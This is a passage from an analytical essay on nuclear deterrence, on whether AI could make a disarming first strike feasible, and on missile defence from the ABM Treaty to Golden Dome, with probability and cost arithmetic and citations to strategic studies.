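The other two methods that Lalwani named, disabling command networks and intercepting missiles in flight, are unlikely to be enough on their own. James Fearon, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), points out that a cyberattack on command networks would only temporarily prevent a rival from launching its weapons. The attacker would still have to destroy them or overthrow the government that owned them. Interceptors would have a reasonable chance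 of stopping a rival's missiles only if an attack had already destroyed most of them.

### What protects nuclear forces

Most nuclear-armed states spread their weapons across several kinds of launcher, so that a breakthrough against one kind does not expose the rest. Britain is an exception and uses only submarines.

| Force | Main protection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles in silos | Concrete, steel and large numbers | Satellites can see where they are |
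| Missiles on trucks | Movement, camouflage and decoys | Most stay in garrisons in peacetime |
| Missiles on submarines | The size of the sea and the difficulty of seeing into it | Many boats are in port at any time |
| Bombers | They can disperse or take off on warning | On the ground they are easy to destroy |
| Command systems | Deep bunkers, aircraft and duplicate networks | Their software may have unknown flaws |

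A silo is a reinforced shaft that only a very close nuclear explosion will destroy, so its safety depends on how accurately the attacker can aim. The distance at which an explosion can crush a silo grows only with the cube root of the explosion's power. Halving a missile's miss distance therefore helps the attacker as much as making the warhead eight times as powerful. The defender can build more silos than it has missiles, which forces the attacker to hit empty ones too. It can also fire its missiles before the attacking warheads land, which is called launch on warning.

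Mobile launchers rely on movement to avoid being found. If a satellite last saw a truck 30 minutes ago and the truck travels at 40 kilometres per hour, it could now be anywhere within 20 kilometres, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. Cutting the delay to 15 minutes shrinks the area by three quarters, but doubling the truck's speed restores it. Roads and terrain make real search areas smaller, but their size still depends on both delay and speed. Crews can also hide under bridges and in tunnels, or move at night and under cloud.

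Submarines are usually the hardest nuclear forces to find. Seawater blocks radar, so hunters rely mainly on sound, and only low-frequency sound travels far. The sea distorts that sound, and growing ship traffic adds to the background noise. In February 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently without either crew having detected the other. Missing even one submarine can be disastrous, because a single Russian Borei-class boat carries 16 missiles, each designed for up to six warheads, or up to 96 in all.

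An attacker could also try to stop the order to retaliate. The American command network consists of more than 150 systems, Lalwani said on 80,000 Hours, and some countries' command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. Governments have also planned for the death of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to make sure it would retaliate even if its leaders were dead.

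### The arithmetic of a perfect strike

Suppose a rival has *n* targets and the attacker destroys each one with probability *k*, independently of the others. On average *n*(1 − *k*) targets survive, and the chance that none survives is *k* to the power *n*. For 100 targets, the results are as follows.

| Chance of destroying each target | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
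| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.999% | 0.001 | 99.9% |

In the earlier example, where coercion would bring a gain worth 10 and retaliation a loss worth 10,000, the stronger state had to be 99.9 per cent sure of avoiding retaliation. The last row of the table, where the attacker misses one target in 100,000, corresponds to that level of certainty.

No weapon is certain to destroy its target, so an attacker would send several at each one. If one warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying a silo, two have a 96 per cent chance and three have a 99.2 per cent chance, provided they fail for unrelated reasons. Even with three warheads per silo, at least one of a hundred silos would more likely than not survive.

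In practice, weapons often fail for the same reason. They may all use the same guidance software, and the whole target list may rest on one belief about where the rival hides its launchers. Suppose an attacker has a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 targets if its assumptions are right, but there is a 10 per cent chance of a shared error that cuts this to 50 per cent. The possibility of that error lowers the chance of destroying every target from about 90 to 81 per cent. It also raises the average number of surviving targets from 0.1 to about 5, almost entirely because about 50 survive when the error occurs. Better weapons cannot raise the chance of destroying every target above 90 per cent unless they also remove the error.

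Shared errors can also improve the attacker's odds of destroying every target. If one assumption determines whether the strike destroys everything or nothing, a 95 per cent chance of destroying each target is also a 95 per cent chance of destroying them all. But in the other 5 per cent of cases, the attacker faces the rival's entire arsenal, and testing individual weapons would not have revealed that risk.

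Dominance would also require success against every rival. If the United States had a 90 per cent chance of disarming any one nuclear-armed state, and the outcomes were independent, it would have an 81 per cent chance of disarming both Russia and China and a 43 per cent chance of disarming all eight of the other nuclear-armed states.

Strategists disagree about whether an attacker must destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons. The main academic view, according to Winter-Levy, is that even a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would devastate the United States, so destroying the other nine tenths would achieve little. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the grounds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. That difference would matter enormously to a government that thought nuclear war was unavoidable. It gives a government much less reason to start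 a war for dominance, because losing two cities would outweigh almost any concession it could extract.

### Earlier windows of vulnerability

The United States has had better opportunities to destroy a rival's nuclear forces than these figures suggest, because those forces were not always large or well protected. One came in September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, when satellites had just disproved the supposed Soviet lead in missiles. Carl Kaysen, an aide to President Kennedy, outlined a surprise attack by a small number of bombers and thought substantial success was fairly probable. But a few surviving weapons could have killed millions of Americans, and the Soviet Union had many more weapons aimed at Western Europe. Kennedy did not adopt the plan.

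The next opportunity to find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces came at sea. From the 1950s the US Navy laid networks of microphones on the seabed. Soviet submarines were noisy, and those based in the north had to pass through the gaps between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. In 1978 the American submarine *Batfish* followed a Soviet missile submarine for more than six weeks without being noticed.

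The Soviet navy was slow to respond to American tracking of its submarines. From the early 1970s, longer-range missiles let its newer submarines threaten the United States from waters near home, where Soviet ships and aircraft could protect them. John Walker, an American navy communications specialist who spied for Moscow from the late 1960s until 1985, helped Soviet officers understand how easily the Americans could follow their submarines. The Soviet navy later introduced much quieter ones. Winter-Levy, drawing on research by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, dates the American advantage from the 1960s to the 1980s, so a rival can evidently leave an important weakness open for well over a decade.

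Tracking submarines was not enough for a disarming strike, because the Soviet Union also had a huge missile force in silos. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* (pimpale, 2026), a blog essay, cites a secret American study from 1983 which found that, under generous assumptions, the accurate new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. For even a 50 per cent chance that none survived, the Americans would have needed a 99.95 per cent chance of destroying each silo. They eventually deployed only 50 MX missiles with up to ten warheads each, far too few to aim one warhead at every silo.

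After the Cold War, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that the balance had moved further towards the attacker. Their 2006 paper on mutual assured destruction, *The End of MAD?*, modelled a surprise American attack on Russia and found that it could plausibly destroy every long-range Russian weapon. At the time, Russia's submarines made about two patrols a year, down from sixty in 1990, its mobile missiles mostly stayed in their garrisons, and its warning system had large gaps.

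*The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) argued more broadly that technology was making nuclear arsenals easier to destroy. It calculated that an American land-based missile's chance of destroying a hardened silo had risen from 54 per cent in 1985 to 74 per cent, and a submarine-launched missile's from 9 to 80 per cent. Better satellites, drones and data processing were also making mobile forces harder to hide. The paper concluded that states could still protect their arsenals but would have to work harder at it.

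Critics accepted much of the engineering but disputed the conclusions drawn from it. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, and Chen Yali replied in *The Fallacy of Nuclear Primacy* (2006) that no president could be confident enough in such a calculation to act on it. The 2006 result also depends on surprise. If Russia had noticed preparations for an attack, it could have sent its submarines to sea and its launchers into the forests, and the attacker would have lost its main advantage in the model.

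Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter doubted in *Should the United States Reject MAD?* (2016) that the United States could keep a useful ability to limit damage from a Chinese nuclear attack once China modernised its forces. Riqiang Wu of Renmin University argued in *Living with Uncertainty* (2020) that China, though unsure that its small force would survive, had long relied on American doubt about being able to destroy it. These replies make a deliberate attack look unlikely, but they do not rebut the claim that nuclear forces take more effort to protect than before. China's later build-up suggests that its leaders agreed with that claim.

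### How AI might reopen the window

pimpale argues that AI could make a disarming strike feasible by making known but expensive technology cheap. The essay is set in the mid-2030s, when AI systems do most programming and much of the engineering, though they need not be superintelligent. Either the United States or China has a clear lead. It uses that lead to mass-produce satellites that can find launchers and submarines, more accurate weapons, and interceptors to stop any missiles that survive. The essay estimates that all this would take two to five years from the point at which the lead became large enough.

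The essay considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible version. Silos, submarine ports, airfields and garrisons are in known places, so the attacker would have to search only for the few submarines at sea. More accurate weapons could also carry smaller warheads. The essay estimates that this might cut civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands and make leaders more willing to consider an attack.

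Part of this forecast, that AI will complete programming tasks lasting several days in the early 2030s, already looks too cautious. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that public models could complete, about half the time, tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours, or more than three working days.

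Engineering also requires construction and experiments, which AI may not speed up as much. Suppose that design takes 70 per cent of a fifteen-year weapons programme, and testing and construction take the rest. AI that made design a hundred times faster would shorten the programme to about 4.6 years, and even instant design would leave 4.5 years. pimpale acknowledges this limit. The shorter end of the two-to-five-year estimate is believable only if AI also speeds up factories and tests, or if the programme needs few of them.

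The argument depends on the attacker improving its weapons faster than the defender can adapt, and on the defender staying at peacetime readiness while the attacker prepares. These conditions are hard to meet together, because the plan includes about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. Any rival with a telescope would notice them and could put its launchers on the road and more submarines to sea. The attacker might disguise the interceptors, but one spy could expose the scheme. It could instead build openly and hope that the rival gave in, but that would give the rival years to respond. The essay concedes that preserving the ability to retaliate is usually much easier than defending against retaliation.

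Winter-Levy warns that a sudden improvement in software could reveal where many Chinese launchers were, using images and signals that the United States had already collected. Pictures for training AI to recognise the launchers are easy to obtain because China shows them in parades. Rivals might not know about the improvement, so they would have no reason to change their habits. This is a stronger case that a window for attack could open suddenly than the one with 100,000 interceptors, although the attacker would still need enough weapons ready to act on the information.

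### Why hiding may stay easier

Fearon replies that the defender has many cheap ways to make its forces harder to find and destroy, even without advanced AI. A commander can choose a launcher's next hiding place by tossing a coin in private. AI could not predict the result, because nobody would have the information needed. Sensors might still detect the launcher once it moved, so the defender must also conceal it.

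Decoys add to the uncertainty. If a state has 50 launchers and 200 convincing copies, the attacker must tell them apart or destroy all 250 vehicles. Thomas MacDonald, a nuclear policy researcher whom Lalwani cites, describes countermeasures as simple as putting nets over roads. The defender can also use AI to design better decoys, as the RAND researcher Edward Geist argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023).

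To find every weapon, an attacker must combine incomplete and conflicting data from many kinds of sensor. According to Fearon, Geist also thinks that results in theoretical computer science show this problem to be intractable for any computer, meaning that the computation needed grows impossibly fast as the problem gets larger. Winter-Levy said he was not sure he would go that far. Such results usually concern the hardest cases, and software often finds good approximate answers in ordinary ones. But a defender can deliberately create hard cases, and an approximate answer may miss a submarine. Geist's argument therefore supports the case for deception but does not prove that a disarming strike is impossible.

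The physics of the sea also makes missile submarines hard to find. AI could combine sonar with measurements of the magnetic disturbance from steel hulls and satellite images of faint wakes. But searching whole oceans would take an enormous number of sensors and underwater drones, most of which have limited range and endurance. Some would have to operate in waters where the rival could jam or remove them. The rival could also play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers as decoys. Tom Stefanick, whose work Winter-Levy cites, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another twenty years. Fearon cites his colleague Andrew Lim's suggestion that if submarines did become easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move them into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake, beyond the reach of hostile ships.

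Even a state that overcame all this could not rehearse the attack. It could test a missile, a sensor or a piece of software, but not thousands of them together against a real enemy trying to deceive it. Testing malicious software on a rival's command network might look like the start of a war. A simulation would contain the attacker's mistaken assumptions, including the kind of shared error that limited success to 90 per cent in the earlier example. Lalwani imagines advisers telling a president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to decide whether to risk the country on that claim.

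These arguments hold only if the defender notices the danger and has time to respond. Fearon accepts that the speed of the response would depend on politics and organisation. He also concedes that he has no answer to AI that could control the minds of leaders or officers, though he considers that fanciful. Even a superpower can be slow to adapt, as the Soviet Union was with its submarines. The reliability of the attack also matters only if leaders fear retaliation more than losing the AI race. Winter-Levy thinks they would, because people know what nuclear war would look like but not how bad life would be if another state won the race.

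If AI advances over many years, the defender's argument is more convincing, because the defender can add nets, decoys and patrols faster than an attacker can build a system that defeats them all. If AI advances within months and mainly improves the analysis of existing data, Pimpale has a better case, but only against forces that are small or poorly hidden, and only if the attacker's armed forces can act on the analysis just as quickly.

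### How China and Russia have responded

China has made the largest changes to its nuclear forces. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) estimates that China had about 290 warheads in 2019 and has about 620 today. Since 2020 it has built some 320 missile silos in three desert fields and added new mobile and submarine-launched missiles. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. At its average growth rate since 2019, about 11.5 per cent a year, China would have roughly 960 by then, so passing 1,000 would require only slightly faster growth.

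The silos greatly increase the number of warheads needed for a disarming strike. Aiming two at each silo would take 640. If each pair had a 96 per cent chance of destroying its silo, about 13 silos would survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all would be about one in 470,000. China does not need to put missiles in every silo, because an attacker that did not know which were empty would have to hit them all.

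Zhang, who used Chinese-language sources, attributes the build-up mainly to China's fear that American weapons and missile defences could leave it unable to retaliate. China had designed its force in the 1980s to hit Soviet cities, and stopped expanding it once it could do so. After 2011 its leaders came to see the United States as the main adversary, and they decided the size of the new force during military reforms in 2015 and 2016. Many American officials instead suspect that China wants to match the United States or to coerce its neighbours. Because the same silos could serve either purpose, the build-up is a clear case of the security dilemma. Zhao (2026), in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, also attributes the worsening nuclear relationship more to widening gaps in perception than to deliberate strategy.

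By this account, China began building silos about four years after deciding on the scale of the force, and it is still expanding the force a decade later. That is uncomfortably slow compared with a window of two to five years. But nobody attacked in the meantime, and China can respond faster in some ways, such as sending more of its existing launchers out of their garrisons.

China is also improving its submarines. On 6 July 2026, one of them fired a missile more than 7,200 kilometres into the Pacific. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as probably a JL-2. From waters near China, a JL-2 could reach Alaska and Hawaii but not the mainland United States. The Pentagon believes that submarines now on duty carry the longer-range JL-3. The JL-3 lets them threaten more of the United States without leaving protected waters, much as longer-range missiles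 did for Soviet submarines in the 1970s.

The Pentagon also reports that China has begun to build a launch-on-warning system, which would mean an attacker could not count on hitting missiles in their silos. In *Launch on warning* (2026), Gorgoń considers the new sensors and chain of command better evidence of a change in Chinese doctrine than the number of warheads. China has traditionally stored its warheads apart from its missiles. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary of the Stockholm peace institute's yearbook, finds that China may now occasionally keep a few warheads mounted on missiles in peacetime.

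Russia already had a large arsenal and has mostly replaced old weapons with new ones. *Putin boosts his stock of nuclear warheads to nine-year high* (Stewart and Hallowell, 2026), a Daily Mail report, cites a SIPRI estimate of 1,796 deployed warheads, 78 more than a year earlier. *Ядерная редакция* (Kornev, 2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Izvestia, describes Russia introducing the heavy Sarmat missile and replacing older Topol-M missiles with mobile Yars ones.

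Russia has also looked for ways around American missile defences, including Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to cross oceans by itself. President Putin promoted it in 2018 as one of six new weapons. Cole (2026), in *What happened to Putin's six nuclear super weapons?*, reports that some of the six have had technical problems and delays.

In *Russia's Nuclear Deterrent and Its Weapons Procurement* (2026), the British defence institute RUSI expects Russia to rely more on accurate missiles in silos and on options for striking early, with mobile launchers and submarines becoming a reserve for retaliation. If this is right, Russia is choosing to protect part of its force by using it quickly instead of hiding it.

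No treaty has limited any of these forces since the end of New START, which allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. SIPRI's higher figure for Russia does not prove a breach, because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry. Either country can now put more warheads on its existing missiles, which would give it more to aim at the other's silos. Because inspections have also ended, each has to guess how many warheads the other has added.

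AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) notes that China has little reason to accept limits while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000 warheads. The three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised to discuss reducing nuclear risks. Their statement included no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). That morning President Trump told Fox News that a country needs only "about ten" nuclear weapons. By that standard, an attacker would have to destroy more than 98 per cent of China's warheads to escape deterrence.

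### How restoring deterrence can cause a war

Several measures that protect nuclear weapons from attack also make accidents or mistaken use more likely. Launchers that drive faster crash more often. Crews that send fewer radio messages to avoid being found are harder to call back. A government that fears losing contact with its forces may let lower-ranking officers decide to launch, which gives more people the ability to start a war.

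Launch on warning is the most dangerous of these measures, because leaders must decide within minutes whether a warning is real. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds.

Suppose each country with such a system has one serious false alarm every ten years, and its leaders have a 1 per cent chance of believing it and launching. The chance of an accidental war over thirty years is then about 6 per cent with two such countries and nearly 9 per cent with three. These values are only illustrative, and countries can make their warning systems more reliable. SIPRI estimates that between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are already on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

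A crisis makes the danger worse. Suppose a government expects 100 units of damage if its rival strikes first, but only 20 if it strikes first itself. To minimise expected damage, it should attack once it thinks the chance of the rival attacking is above 20 per cent. If the rival's forces are secure enough that striking first would still bring 90 units of damage, the threshold rises to 90 per cent. An ability to disarm a rival can therefore fall far short of dominance and still turn mutual fear into war. Fearon considers this kind of escalation more likely than a planned surprise attack. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, stresses that leaders act on what they believe, so even an imaginary breakthrough could provoke an attack.

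Conventional weapons can cause the same fear. A state whose radars or command posts are attacked in an ordinary war may think the attacker is preparing a nuclear strike. Cole reports that Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, wrote in November 2026 that massive non-nuclear attacks could justify a preventive nuclear attack. Medvedev makes such threats often, so this one is weak evidence of what Russia would do.

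AI may further shorten the time for decisions. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball warns that leaders under stress may trust confident-sounding AI advice over their own judgement. He agrees with the widely accepted principle that humans must authorise any launch, but considers this insufficient because a person with a few minutes and a misleading list of options has little real control. He proposes that the nuclear powers agree to keep effective human control, equip their command systems with automatic barriers against escalation, and give up plans for immediate retaliation.

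The last proposal is safest for states that have other ways to protect their weapons. A government with quiet submarines at sea can wait until it knows whether an attack is real. One that relies on silos might lose most of its force by waiting, so it would first have to put more missiles on submarines or trucks. If RUSI is right, Russia is doing the opposite.

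## National missile defence from Reagan to Golden Dome

A state that could not destroy all of a rival's missiles on the ground might hope to shoot down the rest in flight, so a missile shield can look like an offensive weapon even if the state built it only to protect its own people. A shield that can stop a dozen warheads is nearly useless against the whole Russian or Chinese arsenal, but it might be enough against the few missiles left after a surprise attack, and its owner would then have less to fear from striking first.

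The strategic effect of missile defence depends on what it protects. Interceptors around missile silos help a state to retaliate, which makes it a less attractive target. Jervis's point that a defence can be offensive applies to interceptors that protect cities, because they could let a state attack with less fear of retaliation. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to defend their whole territories, but the United States withdrew in 2002.

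### From the ABM Treaty to Golden Dome

Soviet leaders at first found the case against defences strange. When American defence secretary Robert McNamara argued for limits in 1967, Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin replied angrily that defence was moral and attack was not. The Soviet Union was already building interceptors around Moscow, and the United States was developing missiles with several warheads each, partly to overwhelm such defences. Britain, with a much smaller force, later spent about £1 billion on Chevaline, a system of decoys and other devices to help its submarines' missiles reach Moscow.

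The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of May 1972 allowed each superpower two defended areas with up to 100 interceptors in each. An amendment in 1974 cut this to one area. The treaty also banned developing or testing interceptors based at sea, in aircraft, in space or on vehicles. The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow. The United States defended missile silos in North Dakota, but closed the site in 1976 after a few months of full operation.

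In a March 1983 speech, President Reagan called for a defence of the whole country that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete", as the Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* recounts. His Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was to attack missiles at every stage of flight, partly with lasers and other beams. Reagan conceded in the speech that defences paired with offensive weapons could look like "fostering an aggressive policy". Within days, the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov accused him of trying to disarm the Soviet Union. At Reykjavik in 1986, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed abolishing all nuclear weapons, but Gorbachev insisted on confining SDI to the laboratory for ten years and Reagan refused. By 1993 the United States had spent about $30 billion on SDI without deploying a defence.

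President George W. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty in June 2002, citing the missile programmes of North Korea, Iran and Iraq. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) says the government rushed to meet a 2004 deadline and exempted the new system from the usual rule of testing weapons before buying them. CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System* records that the 44th interceptor went into its silo in Alaska in November 2017. According to the Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2026), the system was meant to stop missiles from countries such as North Korea, not advanced Russian or Chinese ones.

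President Trump set a broader aim for Golden Dome in his order of 27 January 2025, which called for a defence against missiles and aircraft from any adversary. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, quote its demand for "proliferated space-based interceptors" that could hit missiles soon after launch. In May 2025, Trump announced that the government had chosen a design with interceptors in orbit and promised to finish it before his term ended in January 2029. However, Lamb and Grego (2026), in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, report that the programme's leaders now plan to focus first on defending against attacks on American leaders or attacks by an emerging missile power. That aim is much closer to the existing system's purpose.

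### Where a missile can be stopped

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) takes about 40 minutes to fly from North Korea to Boston. The American Physical Society divides the flight into three phases.

| Phase | Length | Advantage for the defence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boost, while the engines burn | 3 to 5 minutes | The exhaust is bright, and one hit stops every warhead on the missile | The interceptor must already be close |
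| Midcourse, coasting through space | 20 to 30 minutes | There may be time for several attempts | Light decoys follow the same path as warheads |
| Terminal, back in the atmosphere | Less than 1 minute | Air slows light decoys more than warheads | Each site protects only a small area |

The 44 interceptors in Alaska and California work in the midcourse phase. Each releases a small vehicle designed to destroy a warhead by colliding with it. The warhead is about a metre long and may travel among balloons, fragments of the rocket and clouds of radar-reflecting strips. An attacker can make balloons that look like warheads or hide a warhead inside a balloon. The vehicle's own sensors detect these objects only about a minute before impact and cannot make out their shapes until the last few seconds.

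An attacker can also disrupt the defence's radars. A one-megaton nuclear explosion 400 kilometres up would create an electrically charged region more than 400 kilometres wide, and radars would struggle to track anything behind it.

Hitting the missile before it releases its warheads avoids the problem of decoys. But ships and aircraft often cannot get close enough, especially to launch sites deep inside Russia or China, so Golden Dome's planners want interceptors in orbit. An interceptor in low orbit circles the Earth about every 90 minutes and spends nearly all of that time out of range of any given launch site.

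In the American Physical Society's design, sensors take about 65 seconds to detect a liquid-fuelled missile and work out its course. An orbital interceptor fired at that moment can reach a missile up to about 1,000 kilometres away. A circle with that radius covers about 3.1 million square kilometres, less than 1 per cent of the band of the Earth's surface that the satellites pass over. On average, only about one satellite in 115 is in range. The Society estimates that, because coverage is uneven, at least 400 satellites are needed to guarantee that one is always in range.

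| Missiles launched together from North Korea | Interceptors needed if they fire almost automatically | Interceptors needed with 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 liquid-fuelled | 400 | 500 |
| 10 liquid-fuelled | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| 1 solid-fuelled | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| 10 solid-fuelled | 16,000 | 36,000 |

Solid-fuelled missiles burn out much sooner, so an interceptor has roughly half as long to reach them. It can therefore cover about half the distance and a quarter of the area, and the defence needs four times as many satellites. These figures assume that every interceptor works and that the system leaves Alaska and some northern cities undefended.

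The defence would work better against missiles launched from across a large country, because different satellites would be in range of different missile fields. It would also work better against missiles launched minutes apart, because new satellites come into range about every 200 seconds. An attacker can avoid both situations by firing many missiles at once from one area. The attacker could also destroy some satellites beforehand to open a gap.

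### How many warheads 44 interceptors could stop

Suppose each ground-based interceptor has a 55 per cent chance of destroying its target, and failures are independent. If the defence fires four at each warhead, 44 interceptors cover 11 warheads. The chance that all four miss is 0.45⁴, or about 4 per cent, so the defence has a 96 per cent chance of stopping each warhead. The chance of stopping all 11 is 0.959¹¹, or about 63 per cent.

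The hit rate, unlike the number of interceptors, is not well established. It comes from 11 successes in 20 tests since 1999, and the tests were easy. Only two used targets with the range of an ICBM, and the successful tests took place when the sun lit the target brightly against a dark sky. The Missile Defense Agency, which runs the programme, has reported a higher rate of 82 per cent, or 92 hits in 112 attempts, but that total includes systems built for shorter-range missiles. DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, the latest public assessment by the Pentagon's testing office, gives no percentage but says the ground-based system can defend the country against "a small number" of missiles with simple countermeasures.

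Twenty tests are also too few to establish the hit rate precisely, since 11 hits in 20 is consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 35 to 75 per cent. At 35 per cent, the chance of stopping all 11 warheads falls to 11 per cent, and at 75 per cent it rises to 96 per cent. According to Business Insider, the physicist Laura Grego estimated in 2017 that each shot had about a 50 per cent chance of hitting in optimistic conditions. At that rate, the chance of stopping all 11 would be about 49 per cent.

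Shared errors are as much a problem for missile defence as for a disarming strike. If there is a 10 per cent chance that a design flaw or mistaken radar data makes every shot fail, the chance of stopping all 11 warheads drops from 63 to 57 per cent.

Decoys weaken the defence far more. If it can't tell them from warheads, it must divide its interceptors among all the objects it detects. The table keeps the 55 per cent hit rate and adds decoys to the same 11 warheads.

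| Decoys per warhead | Objects to attack | Interceptors per object | Average number of warheads that get through | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 4 | 0.5 | 63% |
| 1 | 22 | 2 | 2.2 | 8% |
| 3 | 44 | 1 | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 9 | 110 | 0.4 | 8.6 | Almost zero |

Even if the attacker used no decoys, the system would be too small to stop some of the "limited" attacks its supporters worry about. Lamb and Grego cite estimates that one Russian submarine could launch 16 missiles with about 100 warheads, and that a small strike meant to coerce the United States might involve 60.

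The same 44 interceptors look more threatening to China. In the earlier example of an attack on China's 320 new silos, about 13 survived. If each surviving silo held a missile with one warhead and no decoys, an average of only about one missile would get past the interceptors. China also has submarines and mobile launchers, and it can add decoys. But a cautious Chinese planner has to assume that the interceptors work better than American tests can prove, and that the United States will build more.

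### Nitze's test

Paul Nitze, who advised Reagan on arms control, proposed in 1985 that any new defence should be able to survive a direct attack and be "cost-effective at the margin". The second condition, usually called Nitze's test, means that adding defence must cost less than adding the missiles or countermeasures needed to defeat it. If a defence fails this test, a rival with a smaller budget can keep its ability to retaliate, and it has a reason to build more missiles each time the defence expands.

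The government priced Golden Dome at $175 billion in May 2025. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, has since raised that figure to $185 billion, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that a system that does what Trump ordered would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years.

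The two figures are not directly comparable, because the government has not published its design and its price seems to cover a shorter period. According to Michigan Public's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026), the CBO analysis reflects "one illustrative approach" and not a specific government proposal. Other assumptions produce larger estimates. *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, estimated $3.6 trillion over 20 years.

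About 60 per cent of the CBO total would pay for interceptors in orbit. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports that the system would keep 7,800 satellites in orbit to attack ten missiles at once, with two shots at each. That is 390 satellites per shot, close to the physicists' figure of 400. Air resistance brings each satellite down after about five years, so the United States would have to buy roughly 30,000 over two decades. The layer would cost $743 billion, or about $74 billion for each missile it could attack at once.

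The American Physical Society puts the price of another ICBM at about $20 million, excluding the silo, warhead and upkeep. Even if the full cost were ten times as high, or $200 million, the defence would cost about 370 times as much as the missile. The physicists' own estimate of the ratio is about 1,000 to one, using the lower missile price and counting only the first set of satellites. The number of satellites needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of missiles launched together, so the average cost per missile is a reasonable estimate of the cost of stopping one more.

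Nobody outside the government can directly check whether the system, at its official cost of $185 billion, would cost less than the missiles it is meant to stop, because the number of those missiles is not public. But if each missile costs $200 million, the system would have to stop more than 900 to break even. Russia and China together have about 750 ICBMs.

Ground-based interceptors also fail the test. Each existing one costs about $70 million, so firing four at an object costs $280 million, even if the object is a decoy balloon. Each replacement will cost more than half a billion dollars, though it will carry several of the vehicles that hit warheads. The GAO, Congress's auditing office, expects the replacements from 2028 at the earliest. Without the orbital layer, the CBO system would still cost $448 billion, according to Defense One (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome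 Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* reports that the system would include 180 long-range interceptors at three sites. At four per object, they could cover 45 objects.

Supporters can argue that an interceptor's cost should be compared with the value of the city it might save, which is far greater. This is a good reason to buy a defence against an attack of fixed size, but a weaker one when the rival can restore the threat to the same city for a fraction of the defence's price. Guetlein has told Congress that he will not put the orbital interceptors into production if they prove unaffordable.

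### How rivals have responded

The Soviet Union responded to SDI less dramatically than SDI's admirers and critics have claimed. In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017), Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, studied a Soviet official's papers and found that the defence industry used SDI to win approval for projects it already wanted, while Soviet scientists recommended cheaper countermeasures such as decoys and extra warheads. In 1987 the Soviet Union tried to launch a prototype orbital laser station, but it fell into the Pacific. The project had begun in the 1970s, before Reagan's speech.

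Russia's first response to the American withdrawal in 2002 was also modest. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. But START II had never entered into force, and many Russian officers disliked it anyway. Russia's arsenal kept shrinking for years because old missiles were wearing out.

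In March 2018 President Putin presented Poseidon and several other new weapons as answers to American defences. Some have other explanations too.

| Weapon | How it evades defences | Evidence of a reaction | Other reasons to build it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avangard, a gliding warhead | It manoeuvres at very high speed, below the reach of midcourse interceptors | Its design goes back to a Soviet project against SDI, and Putin linked it to the 2002 withdrawal | It can also attack well-defended military targets |
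| Sarmat, a heavy ICBM | It carries many warheads and decoys, and can approach from the south | Putin presented it as an answer to missile defence | Russia had to replace an ageing Soviet missile made in Ukraine |
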